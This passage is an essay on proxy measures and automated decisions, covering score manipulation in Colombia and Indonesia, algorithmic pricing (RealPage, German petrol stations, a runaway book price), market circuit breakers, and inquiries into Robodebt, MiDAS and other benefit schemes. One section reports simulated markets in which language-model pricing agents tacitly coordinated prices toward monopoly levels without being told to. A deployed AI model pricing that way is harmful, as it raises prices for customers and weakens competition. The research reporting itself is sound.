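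People further from the borrowers were little help. Rating agencies employed experts who could have questioned the agencies' default models, which relied on credit scores and similar data. Rajan and colleagues note that Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for no-documentation loans by about 60%, but only in November 2007, after the crisis had begun.

### Colombia's poverty score

Loan officers mostly used their leeway to make scores more reliable, but local officials in Colombia used theirs to falsify them. In the 1990s, the Colombian government began using a score from 0 (the poorest) to 100 to select people for subsidised health insurance. Municipal staff interviewed households about their housing, schooling, earnings and possessions, and a computer program calculated the score from the answers. City families who scored 47 or less qualified.

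Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. In the early years there was no clear break in the scores at the cutoff of 47. Sometime after July 1997, the national government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 there were far more families just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

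Camacho and Conover ruled out several innocent explanations. The arithmetic of the formula does not produce a break at 47. Colombia's 1999 recession does not explain the break either, because they found none when they applied the formula to national surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers did not determine benefits. Municipalities had also not shifted their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods.

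Some households lied, and some families reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview. But much of the evidence points to officials. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave them all a score of 31. Their answers about schooling, earnings and possessions were identical, and the same supervisor and data clerk had handled all the interviews. Across the country, Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them fell below the cutoff. They estimate that scores were changed for about three million people, a third of the number who should have qualified.

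In most cases the recorded answers added up to the recorded score, because whoever cheated had changed the answers and let the program calculate the total. An auditor who recalculated the scores would therefore have found little wrong. A chart of all the scores shows the problem immediately, as graphs did with the lead-screening fault in Boston. Statistical monitoring could have caught the fraud even though the people closest to the data were taking part in it.

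Officials seem to have lowered scores to win votes. The excess of scores below 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before the next one. It was slightly smaller in places with more newspaper readers or community organisations, which suggests that local scrutiny helped a little. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that some people whose scores fell may have been truly poor. In those cases, officials were correcting a bad measure, like the doctors who put outpatients on the pre-bedcare list. But officials who only wanted to correct errors would have had no reason to correct more of them before a close election.

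Disclosure of the formula best explains why the break appeared when it did and exactly at 47, but residents' understanding of the program also changed. At first, many thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and politicians arranged extra interviews before elections. As residents learned that they needed a low score, false scores became more useful to politicians, at about the time that the formula made such scores easier to produce. The loss of human judgment explains very little, since the cutoff had also applied before 1998. Officials could not change the consequences of a score, but they still controlled the answers used to calculate it.

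In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire with a secret formula. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. But Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals still manipulated the new system.

### Indonesia's question about televisions

Indonesia's asset score resembles Colombia's poverty score, but the government has never published the formula. The government interviews about 25 million households every three or four years to decide who gets benefits. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) had the 2015 questionnaire randomly varied across the country's 34 provinces. Interviewers in about half the provinces asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, while those in the rest asked how many rooms the home had. Another question asked about either SIM cards or modern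 toilets.

The government did not use the new answers in its formula, but households could not have known that. A family could reasonably think that owning a television would count against it, now or in the next round. The researchers calculated that, if the question had counted, many owners could have raised their chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points by denying they had a television.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked all respondents about televisions. Households in the provinces with the television question were 15% less likely to report owning one, even though this survey had nothing to do with benefits. But shops in those provinces had not sold fewer televisions. Sales would have had to fall by 61% to reduce ownership that much so quickly, and Banerjee and colleagues attribute at least 96% of the drop to false answers. The drop had disappeared a year later.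 The questions about SIM cards, rooms and toilets had no detectable effect.

The study's title refers to distortion in what people buy, and its result on this is reassuring. A poverty score would harm poor families if it led them to go without useful possessions. England and Scotland once taxed windows as a sign of wealth, and people boarded up their windows. Indonesia's score uses 34 items whose weights are secret, so a family can't know how much it would gain by giving up any one possession.

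The result is less reassuring about the score's accuracy, because the false answers in the later survey suggest that some families were willing to game it. The study did not measure how many families lied in the 2015 interviews that decided their benefits. It also tested only households, whereas in Colombia officials altered answers on a large scale.

The Indonesian households had an incentive to game the score but had not seen the formula, and they changed their answers more than their behavior. This is consistent with the view that disclosure made the difference in Colombia, but cannot confirm it, because households in every Indonesian province lacked the formula. The Kenyan trial, which disclosed formulas at random, is better evidence that disclosure increases gaming. The Indonesian study does not test the effect of human judgment, because in every province interviewers recorded the answers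 and a formula produced the score.

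## Records of automatic pricing and market triggers

Pricing software often runs without anyone checking each decision, and it leaves a public record that outsiders can study. In one simple case, two booksellers' programs raised the price of a biology book past $23 million.

### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how in 2011 a researcher in his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

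Eisen watched the prices and worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full cycle therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is growth of 26.8% a day. At that rate the price doubles about every three days, and a book that starts at $100 passes $23 million in 52 days. The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath charged $106.23, presumably because somebody had finally looked, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97.

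Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Both sellers used the other's price as a proxy for the book's value, which failed because neither price depended on buyers any more. Neither program had a limit to prevent an absurd price. Anyone who glanced at the page would have noticed the error, but a line of code comparing the prices of the new copies with the used ones at $35.54 would also have caught it.

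### How RealPage's software set rents

Pricing software also influences apartment rents, which are harder to refuse than the price of a book. RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US provider of software for pricing rented apartments. Its products AIRM and YieldStar recommend a rent for each floor plan every day. Until recently, they used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases and occupancy.

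The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and described how the company's rent recommendations became actual rents. Each morning, a property manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or set a different rent. Managers could accept many recommendations at once, but had to write a specific business reason for each one they declined. A RealPage adviser reviewed the reasons and took disagreements to the manager's superior. This made the recommendation a default that was hard to override, even though the manager formally made the decision.

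An "auto-accept" function applied smaller rent changes without a manager's approval. By default, it accepted changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, though landlords could alter those limits or turn the function off. A partial setting applied larger changes up to the limit, so if the limit was 4% and the software recommended a 5% rise, the rent went up by 4%. According to the department, RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn auto-accept on with limits of 0%, which meant it accepted no changes, so that later they would only have to decide how far to raise the limits.

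RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

These figures are hard to interpret. On a rent of $2,000, a 5% band allows a difference of $100 either way, and a manager might often have chosen a price in that range without the software. The figures also do not separate managers who agreed with the software from those who thought an override wasn't worth the trouble. But they also miss some of the software's influence. It used competitors' data to adjust the prices of individual apartments and lease lengths after the manager had decided, so it would have affected the prices of even a landlord who overrode every recommendation.

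### What the settlement changed

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the remedy and the allegations against RealPage and landlords. The department alleged that they had unlawfully shared confidential data and agreed to use software that aligned the landlords' rents, and that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software. It also objected to rules in the software that favoured rent increases. Recommended rents could not go below a floor based on competitors' rents but could exceed the matching ceiling.

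Under the settlement, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data to recommend a rent for a particular building, with narrow exceptions. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Each landlord must choose its own auto-accept limits, and RealPage may not require or reward acceptance. If recommendations can exceed the ceiling by some percentage, they must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts seven years unless the government ends it early.

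A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV noted that the state's own case was continuing. Renters had sued separately in Tennessee, where the court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Some of the Tennessee litigation may continue, since Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* describes negotiations over a possible further settlement, to which state attorneys general object.

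The settlement gives managers more room to interpret recommendations, but a landlord can still set wide limits and accept every one. The restrictions on data probably matter more, because they change the recommendations themselves.

Estimates of the cost to renters vary. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) studied buildings from 2005 to 2019 and found that pricing software lowered rents in downturns and raised them in recoveries, as an attentive landlord would. But the data best fitted a model in which users of the same software maximised their joint profit, which added an average of $25 a month to each apartment's rent. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost higher for 2023, at $70 a month according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis*. Both estimates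 depend on a model of what landlords would have charged independently. Pooled data can also change rents without collusion, a possibility that *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) set out to test.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a government unit. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used price data from January 2016 to December 2018 to study what happened when stations began using pricing software. The software became widely available in 2017, but no public record showed who had bought it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station altered its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About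 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

A station's decision to buy software may depend on things the data do not show, such as its manager's skill or changes in the local market, so a simple comparison of stations would probably understate the effect. To deal with this, the researchers based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software. On average, adoption raised the margin between retail and wholesale prices by about 9%, but the effect depended on competition:

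| Stations in the postcode | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 cents a litre, about 38% |

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the published version, reports the same pattern and extends it to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted algorithmic pricing.

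Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted automatic pricing. By then, a station was more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, and the more expensive station was less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues infer that the programs had learned that undercutting isn't profitable when the rival always follows. They had no direct evidence that any company broke the law.

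### Pricing by language-model agents

Sellers can now also hand pricing to an agent built on a large language model such as Claude or GPT. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that such systems are too new to have produced much public data, so the evidence comes from simulated markets.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four agents in a market where each unit cost 1.00 to supply. Sellers who each maximised their own profit would charge about 1.33, and a monopolist would charge 2.05. Each seller had a reason to undercut the others, since charging 1.50 while they stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Lee told the agents to maximise long-run profit, did not mention coordination and gave them no way to communicate. Markets of four Claude agents still captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Gemini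 markets captured 72%, DeepSeek markets 24% and GPT markets none. All four models were their makers' cheapest versions.

The GPT agents' prices never settled and drifted above even the monopoly level, where the agents lost customers, so they were not competing harder. Their mistake was similar to the booksellers'. An owner who looked at these results would have wanted to step in, whereas the owner of a Claude agent would have seen excellent profits.

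The information an agent sees also affects the prices it sets. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of prices, including their rivals', kept prices high, while those that saw only summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing less often moved towards the competitive level. In separate tests in a market with less severe competition, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each lowered prices more than any other single change.

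Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent with a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it whenever it failed to sell. From the third round the agent charged the same price as the program, so the two shared the customers and the program kept raising its price. By round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed. Each seller's price pushed the other's up, as with the booksellers' programs, but this time both sellers profited.

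High prices can also fall back toward the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues found that two agents with long-term goals charged 22% more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. The excess rose to 36% with three sellers but was only 3% with five. Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning program also prevented lasting coordination. Mixing different language models is less reliable protection, since Lee found that mixed markets were not significantly less collusive on average than markets with a single model.

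### Missing judgment or better pursuit of profit?

Most of these price increases are not proxy drift, because the sellers wanted profit and the software delivered it. A German petrol station manager who had read and approved every price would have had little reason to reject the ones that raised the margin. Bichler and colleagues mention commercial systems in which an agent prepares price changes for a person to approve. That person could catch an absurd price, but has an interest in approving a profitable one.

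Profit is arguably itself a proxy. A society lets companies pursue it partly because, in a competitive market, they usually have to serve customers well to earn it. When pricing programs stop undercutting each other, profit becomes a worse sign of good service. But the restraint that has failed is competition, which human pricing managers can also weaken. The Justice Department alleged that staff at rival landlords exchanged information about rents by telephone and email as well as through RealPage's software.

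RealPage's handling of overrides offers some support for the view that human judgment held prices down. If a manager wanted to cut a rent when the software recommended a rise, the adviser stopped the process and contacted the manager's superior. A manager who has watched people view an apartment and leave has soft information that may justify a cut. The White House economists argue that prices above the competitive level can last when overriding the software is burdensome. Even so, the manager would cut the rent to fill the building, not out of concern for what tenants in general pay, so human judgment protected renters only while landlords were really competing for them.

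### China's circuit breaker

A stock-market circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far, so that people have time to take in the news before they buy or sell. China introduced one on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market closed for the day.

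The index fell 5% on the first afternoon, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within a few minutes of trading resuming, the index reached the 7% limit. On 7 January, trading paused at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened. It resumed at 9:57, and about two minutes later the market closed for the day. The securities regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after it had been in force for four trading days.

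The two limits were so close together that the pause gave investors a reason to sell quickly. Suppose an investor needs cash that day and the index is already down 5%. Another fall of two percentage points will make selling impossible, so the investor sells as soon as trading resumes. Other investors reason the same way, and their sales cause the closure they feared. As in the model of bank prices that anticipate a rescue, the number that triggered the action already reflected people's expectations of that action. The regulator said that the circuit breaker had drawn the index towards its limits but had not been the main cause of the fall.

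The limits in the United States are wider than China's were. Trading pauses when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, pauses again at 13%, and stops for the day at 20%. The first pause was triggered on four days in March 2020, and the index didn't fall as far as 13% on any of them. This suggests that the width of the limits mattered, though the comparison isn't a controlled test, because the two markets had different investors and news. More human discretion might not have helped, because if an official had decided when to close the Chinese market, investors would have tried to guess the decision and sold ahead of it.

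### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges let traders bet with far more money than they have deposited. A trader with $1,000 might hold a $10,000 position in bitcoin. A fall of 10% would use up the whole deposit, so the exchange closes the position automatically before then, in a process called liquidation:

1. The exchange's software continually compares the trader's losses with the deposit.
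2. When too little of the deposit remains, the software sells the position.
3. The sale pushes the price down, which can bring other traders to their own limits.
4. If the sale does not cover the loss, an insurance fund pays the difference.
5. If the fund cannot cover it, many exchanges forcibly close the profitable positions of traders on the other side of the market.

The third step can turn a fall into a cascade. If every dollar of forced sales triggers another 50 cents of forced sales, an initial $1 billion grows to $2 billion in total. At 80 cents, the total is $5 billion. At a dollar or more, the selling continues until buyers step in or no vulnerable positions remain.

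On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in liquidations within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. Some exchanges also automatically closed profitable positions to cover losses that the liquidations had not. This hurt traders who had made one bet to offset another, because the exchange could close the profitable bet and leave the losing one open.

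Most of these liquidations enforced terms that the traders had accepted, and delay would have moved their losses onto other people. But one group relied on a bad proxy for the value of traders' deposits. Many traders had deposited USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar. Its price fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance, while it stayed close to a dollar on some other markets. Binance valued deposits at the prices on its own market, so its software treated these traders as much poorer than they were. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation for the failure of USDe and two other tokens, and changed how it valued them.

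A person comparing two screens would have noticed the gap in the price of USDe. But nobody could have reviewed 1.6 million accounts in time, since even at one minute each the review would have taken more than 26,000 hours. A second source of prices built into the software could have caught the error fast enough.

### Limits that make automatic pricing work

Most automatic pricing causes no such trouble. Airlines were the first to use software to adjust prices to demand, and Calder-Wang and Kim note that the practice later spread to hotels, car rentals and groceries. Automatic pricing can also help customers. Assad and colleagues found that German petrol stations with no local rival lowered their highest prices after adopting the software.

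Simple limits can contain many of the failures. If the booksellers had capped increases at 8% a week, RealPage's default, a $100 book would have cost no more than about $185 after 52 days. But such a cap only slows a bad loop. A $2,000 rent that rises by 8% a week will pass $2,700 in four weeks, so somebody still has to check the prices in the meantime. An absolute ceiling stops the loop, though the seller has to revise it when costs change. Comparison with an independent price can catch errors that both kinds of limit would miss, such as the false fall in USDe. A trading halt also needs enough room between its limits, which China's lacked.

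None of these safeguards would have caught the increase in German petrol margins. Where both stations in a market adopted the software, prices rose by about four cents a litre. Any station has to vary its prices by much more than that to follow the wholesale price, so no single price looked wrong, and the station owners had no reason to complain. Researchers could detect the change only because a public authority had required every station in the country to report its prices.

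## Official inquiries into automatic debts, penalties and benefit cuts

Benefit agencies do not publish their decisions, so outsiders usually learn about a faulty rule from the people it harms. The details emerge only if someone with the power to demand documents investigates. Official inquiries and reviews have examined four schemes in which a number led to a debt, a penalty or a loss of benefits. In each scheme, the agency had removed, or never included, a human judgment that the decision needed.

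| Scheme | Number | What it led to | Missing human step | Time until it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Yearly pay, averaged over fortnights | A debt, often with a 10% penalty | An officer checking when the person had earned the money | About four and a half years |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Mismatch between claimants' and employers' records | A finding of fraud, with a fine | An officer judging whether the claimant meant to deceive | Nearly two years |
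| Child Benefit, UK | Weeks apparently spent abroad | Immediate suspension of payments | A check for a current job in the UK | About three months |
| Jobseeker penalties, Australia | Count of missed requirements | Cancellation of payments | A decision on whether cancellation was appropriate | 27 months |

### Robodebt

In Australia, a person's income support depends on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings, while employers report yearly pay to the tax office. For years, the Department of Human Services treated a mismatch between the two as a reason to review someone's file, and it reviewed about 20,000 files a year. A compliance officer examined the file, dealt with the recipient and could use legal powers to get information from the employer before deciding whether there was a debt.

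From 2015 a new scheme, later known as Robodebt, treated the mismatch itself as evidence of a debt. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the description of the process by the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023:

1. Software compared the pay an employer had reported with what the recipient had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain.
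3. If the recipient did not respond, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever the average was more than the recipient could earn before losing benefit, the software assumed an overpayment and raised a debt.
5. The department took the money from the person's current benefits, or pursued former recipients through debt collectors and their tax refunds.

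Suppose somebody earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$26,000 in all. They then lose the job and spend the other 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting no income each time. If software averages the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, it gets A$1,000 a fortnight, so this person appears to have hidden A$13,000. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. A 10% penalty brings the bill to A$6,435, although the person owes nothing.

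The software often averaged over the period of employment the employer had given, so the result could depend on those dates. With the right dates, the person in the example would have had no debt. But correct dates did not help people whose hours varied from one fortnight to the next.

The department dropped the officer's review because it had far more mismatches than its officers could check. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a National Anti-Corruption Commission report on six people involved in the scheme, describes how officials developed the plan. In late 2014 they counted 866,857 unexamined mismatches from three tax years, while the department had enough staff to review only about 30,000 a year. At that rate, the backlog would have taken 29 years to clear. One manager expected the scheme to save nearly A$1 billion over four years.

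That hope seems to have rested on a misreading of the earlier reviews. Officers had concentrated on the files most likely to contain an overpayment, and the Royal Commission thought that most of the money had probably already come from those files. The remaining mismatches were weaker evidence of overpayment. Mortgage investors had made a similar error about borrowers nobody had screened.

### Why the warnings failed

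Several people who read the proposal saw its flaws. In November 2014 policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefit rules, advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. They warned that some debts would be too high and that the department could not defend them before a tribunal. A lawyer there gave similar but more guarded advice in December. Two officials who had attended early meetings later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had thought the plan laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but neither said so at the time to the department proposing it.

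The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that the way officials assessed income would not change. The anti-corruption commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the proposal.

Planners had also counted on appeals. One witness recalled a consensus that internal reviews and appeals already dealt with the risk of inaccurate debts. That assumption was more plausible when an officer investigated first and used averaged income only in limited circumstances. Under Robodebt, appeals had to catch errors that officers had previously prevented, and the people appealing had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier.

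A pilot in 2015 also indicated that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they were based on averages, according to the passages that Self Employed Australia quotes. But managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. These measures were proxies too, and a false debt counted towards both. In 2016 the department told its minister that the scheme was a great success.

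In January 2017 a long-serving employee told a journalist that the system was producing incorrect debts and that staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. Within 15 minutes of hearing about this, the minister dictated a response that did not address the incorrect debts. The department later added a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

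Outside bodies also failed to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The anti-corruption commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued even though many tribunal decisions rejected the use of averaging. Each decision could cancel one person's debt without changing the formula.

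The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful. This was five years after the first policy advice against the plan and nearly three years after the scheme attracted heavy public criticism. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

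People did notice that the number was wrong, some of them before it had produced any debts, but they had no way to change the rule. To address this, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended, among other measures, better ways for front-line staff to report problems, publication of important first-instance tribunal decisions, and access for independent experts to the rules in automated systems. These measures would make it harder for a department to ignore what its staff and the tribunals had found, though they would not bring back an officer's review of every file.

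### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared what people said in their unemployment benefit claims with what their employers reported. If the two conflicted, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply in time, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any employee considering the case. The fine could be four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, and the agency could collect the money from wages and tax refunds. According to claimants who later sued, the software also spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings.

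A mismatch between two records may show that the agency overpaid someone, but fraud also requires intent. The claimant may have misunderstood a question, or the employer may have entered the wrong date. An employee who spoke to both could try to find out what had happened, but the software treated the mismatch as a sign of dishonesty.

Appeals, lawsuits and press reports exposed the problem, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings of fraud in August 2015. Reviews of past findings then produced these figures:

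| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Staff had some part | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |

Nobody assigned cases to staff at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and the comparison does not show that staff cut the error rate in half. Staff may have received more of the cases in which the claimant had replied or the evidence was stronger. The phrase "some part" may also cover anything from a proper investigation to a quick look.

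The figures also leave out anyone whom staff cleared, because the reviews covered only cases that had ended in a finding of fraud. Michigan's 47.5% error rate therefore doesn't show how many false findings staff prevented. Suppose the software flags 100 people, of whom 93 are innocent, and staff clear 87 of the innocent people. Six false findings and seven true ones remain, so 46% of the findings are wrong even though staff prevented nearly all the harm. If the software instead flags 100 people of whom 47 are innocent, and staff approve every case, the error rate is about the same, at 47%, although staff have prevented no harm.

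The second row of the table is also evidence against human review. Staff took part in 6,872 findings of fraud that were later overturned on review. They may have trusted the software too much, or had only the same two conflicting records to work from. A person who sees only the number that triggered a case has little basis for overruling the software.

### Child Benefit and the missing employment check

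The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants usually have to live in the UK, but some move abroad without telling HMRC. In 2024 HMRC began using airline data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to look for them. If the data suggested that a claimant had been away for at least 12 weeks, HMRC could suspend the payments at once and ask for proof of residence.

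HMRC knew that the travel data were a weak proxy for living abroad. The data recorded who intended to travel, so they could include people who had cancelled a trip. At first they also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry could seem never to have returned. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked the payroll tax system for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK, and let the payments continue if they found any.

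HMRC dropped this early check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the main reason was staffing. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It considered the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after it had suspended the payments. Operational staff made this decision at a workshop, without a formal assessment of the risks.

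HMRC says that its staff suspended the payments, so the process was not fully automatic. But those staff no longer had to look at the evidence most likely to show that the travel data were wrong.

The auditors compared the pilot with the first rollout:

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Confirmed eligible | 34% | 37% |
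| Removed by the employment check | 13%, before suspension | 22%, after suspension |
| Still undecided in April 2026 | None | 3% |

The fall from 54% to 38% does not measure the effect of dropping the check, because the auditors counted the people whom the check removed in both periods. They warn that the two stages are hard to compare and that they did not audit HMRC's figures. HMRC attributes the fall to a later decision to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, without sending documents. The auditors agree that this probably made eligibility easier to establish. HMRC also used a simpler employment check in the rollout, which tended to favour the claimant, so some of the people it cleared may have been ineligible.

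Two other changes came at the same time. Claimants who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received an untested 14-page letter from HMRC with more than 70 questions. The travel data also now covered absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and discovered it only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants flagged by the data had stayed about the same, so nothing seemed wrong. But the longer period made matches more likely to concern old absences, and some of the children had not been born when the claimant was away.

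The table allows a rough estimate of what the check could have prevented. HMRC eventually restored payments to 5,327 claimants because they had jobs in the UK. If it had run the check first, they would have kept their payments throughout, but 8,829 other eligible claimants would still have lost theirs for a time. Even in the pilot, where experienced staff did the check, 39% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended turned out to be eligible. The check spared many families, but it could not make the travel data reliable or help the self-employed, whom the payroll system does not cover.

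The National Audit Office says in a summary that more than 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. This figure appears to exclude the 5,327 who got their payments back through the employment check. Together the two groups make up 59% of the rollout's cases.

The problem came to light quickly. HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and thousands a week from mid-September. It handled 132 calls about the scheme in the week of 15 September and 2,156 in the week of 13 October. Much of the increase came from the growing number of cases, but calls also rose from 4% to 13% of open cases. HMRC was also watching total complaints about Child Benefit, which did not rise. Journalists and members of parliament took up the issue in mid-October. By the end of the month HMRC had stopped opening enquiries and resumed checking employment records.

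This was much faster than the response to Robodebt, perhaps because a family notices at once when a regular payment stops, while a debt notice about work done years ago is harder to dispute. HMRC also accepted within weeks that it had a problem, whereas the Australian departments defended Robodebt for years.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the employment check back at the beginning. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and the travel data include ferries and trains. At first HMRC opened only 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every one. HMRC estimates that the first rollout will still save £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year, mainly because it opened fewer cases than planned.

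### Jobseeker penalties after a change in the law

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises people on income support who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. Outsourced employment providers record a demerit for each failure without a valid reason. Somebody with five demerits can enter the "Penalty Zone" after an assessment by Services Australia, the government's benefits agency. In this zone, the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. The third cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

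Before April 2022, the law required Services Australia to impose these penalties on anyone without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officers also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for example when somebody missed a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but turned up later the same day.

The software stayed the same after the law began requiring officers to consider whether cancelling a payment was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how an officer still judged the person's excuse and recorded a failure if it was not good enough. At the third failure in the Penalty Zone, the system cancelled the payment immediately. Although an officer handled every case, nobody considered whether cancellation was appropriate, because the officers did not know they had to and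 the software gave them no opportunity.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had prepared the amendment, believed the change would only support existing practice. Its policy staff thought its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean, and described discussing this and other points as "critically important". The department repeated that processes would stay the same, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

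Ordinary quality checks were unlikely to find the error because they tested the software against the department's own business rules, which were out of date. A chart of cancellations would probably not have helped either, since the software was doing what it had done before. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, about 17 months after the law changed, while advising the department on something else. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July, almost ten months after it learned that the fault might exist.

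By then the system had made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of people using the employment service.

The department's compensation decisions give a rough idea of how often an officer's judgment would have changed the outcome. It chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the new discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people (68%), at an average of about A$1,440 each. Its own reviewers therefore seem to have concluded that cancellation was wrong in most cases. They made these decisions in hindsight and under heavy criticism, however, and officers using the discretion at the time might have cancelled more of the payments.

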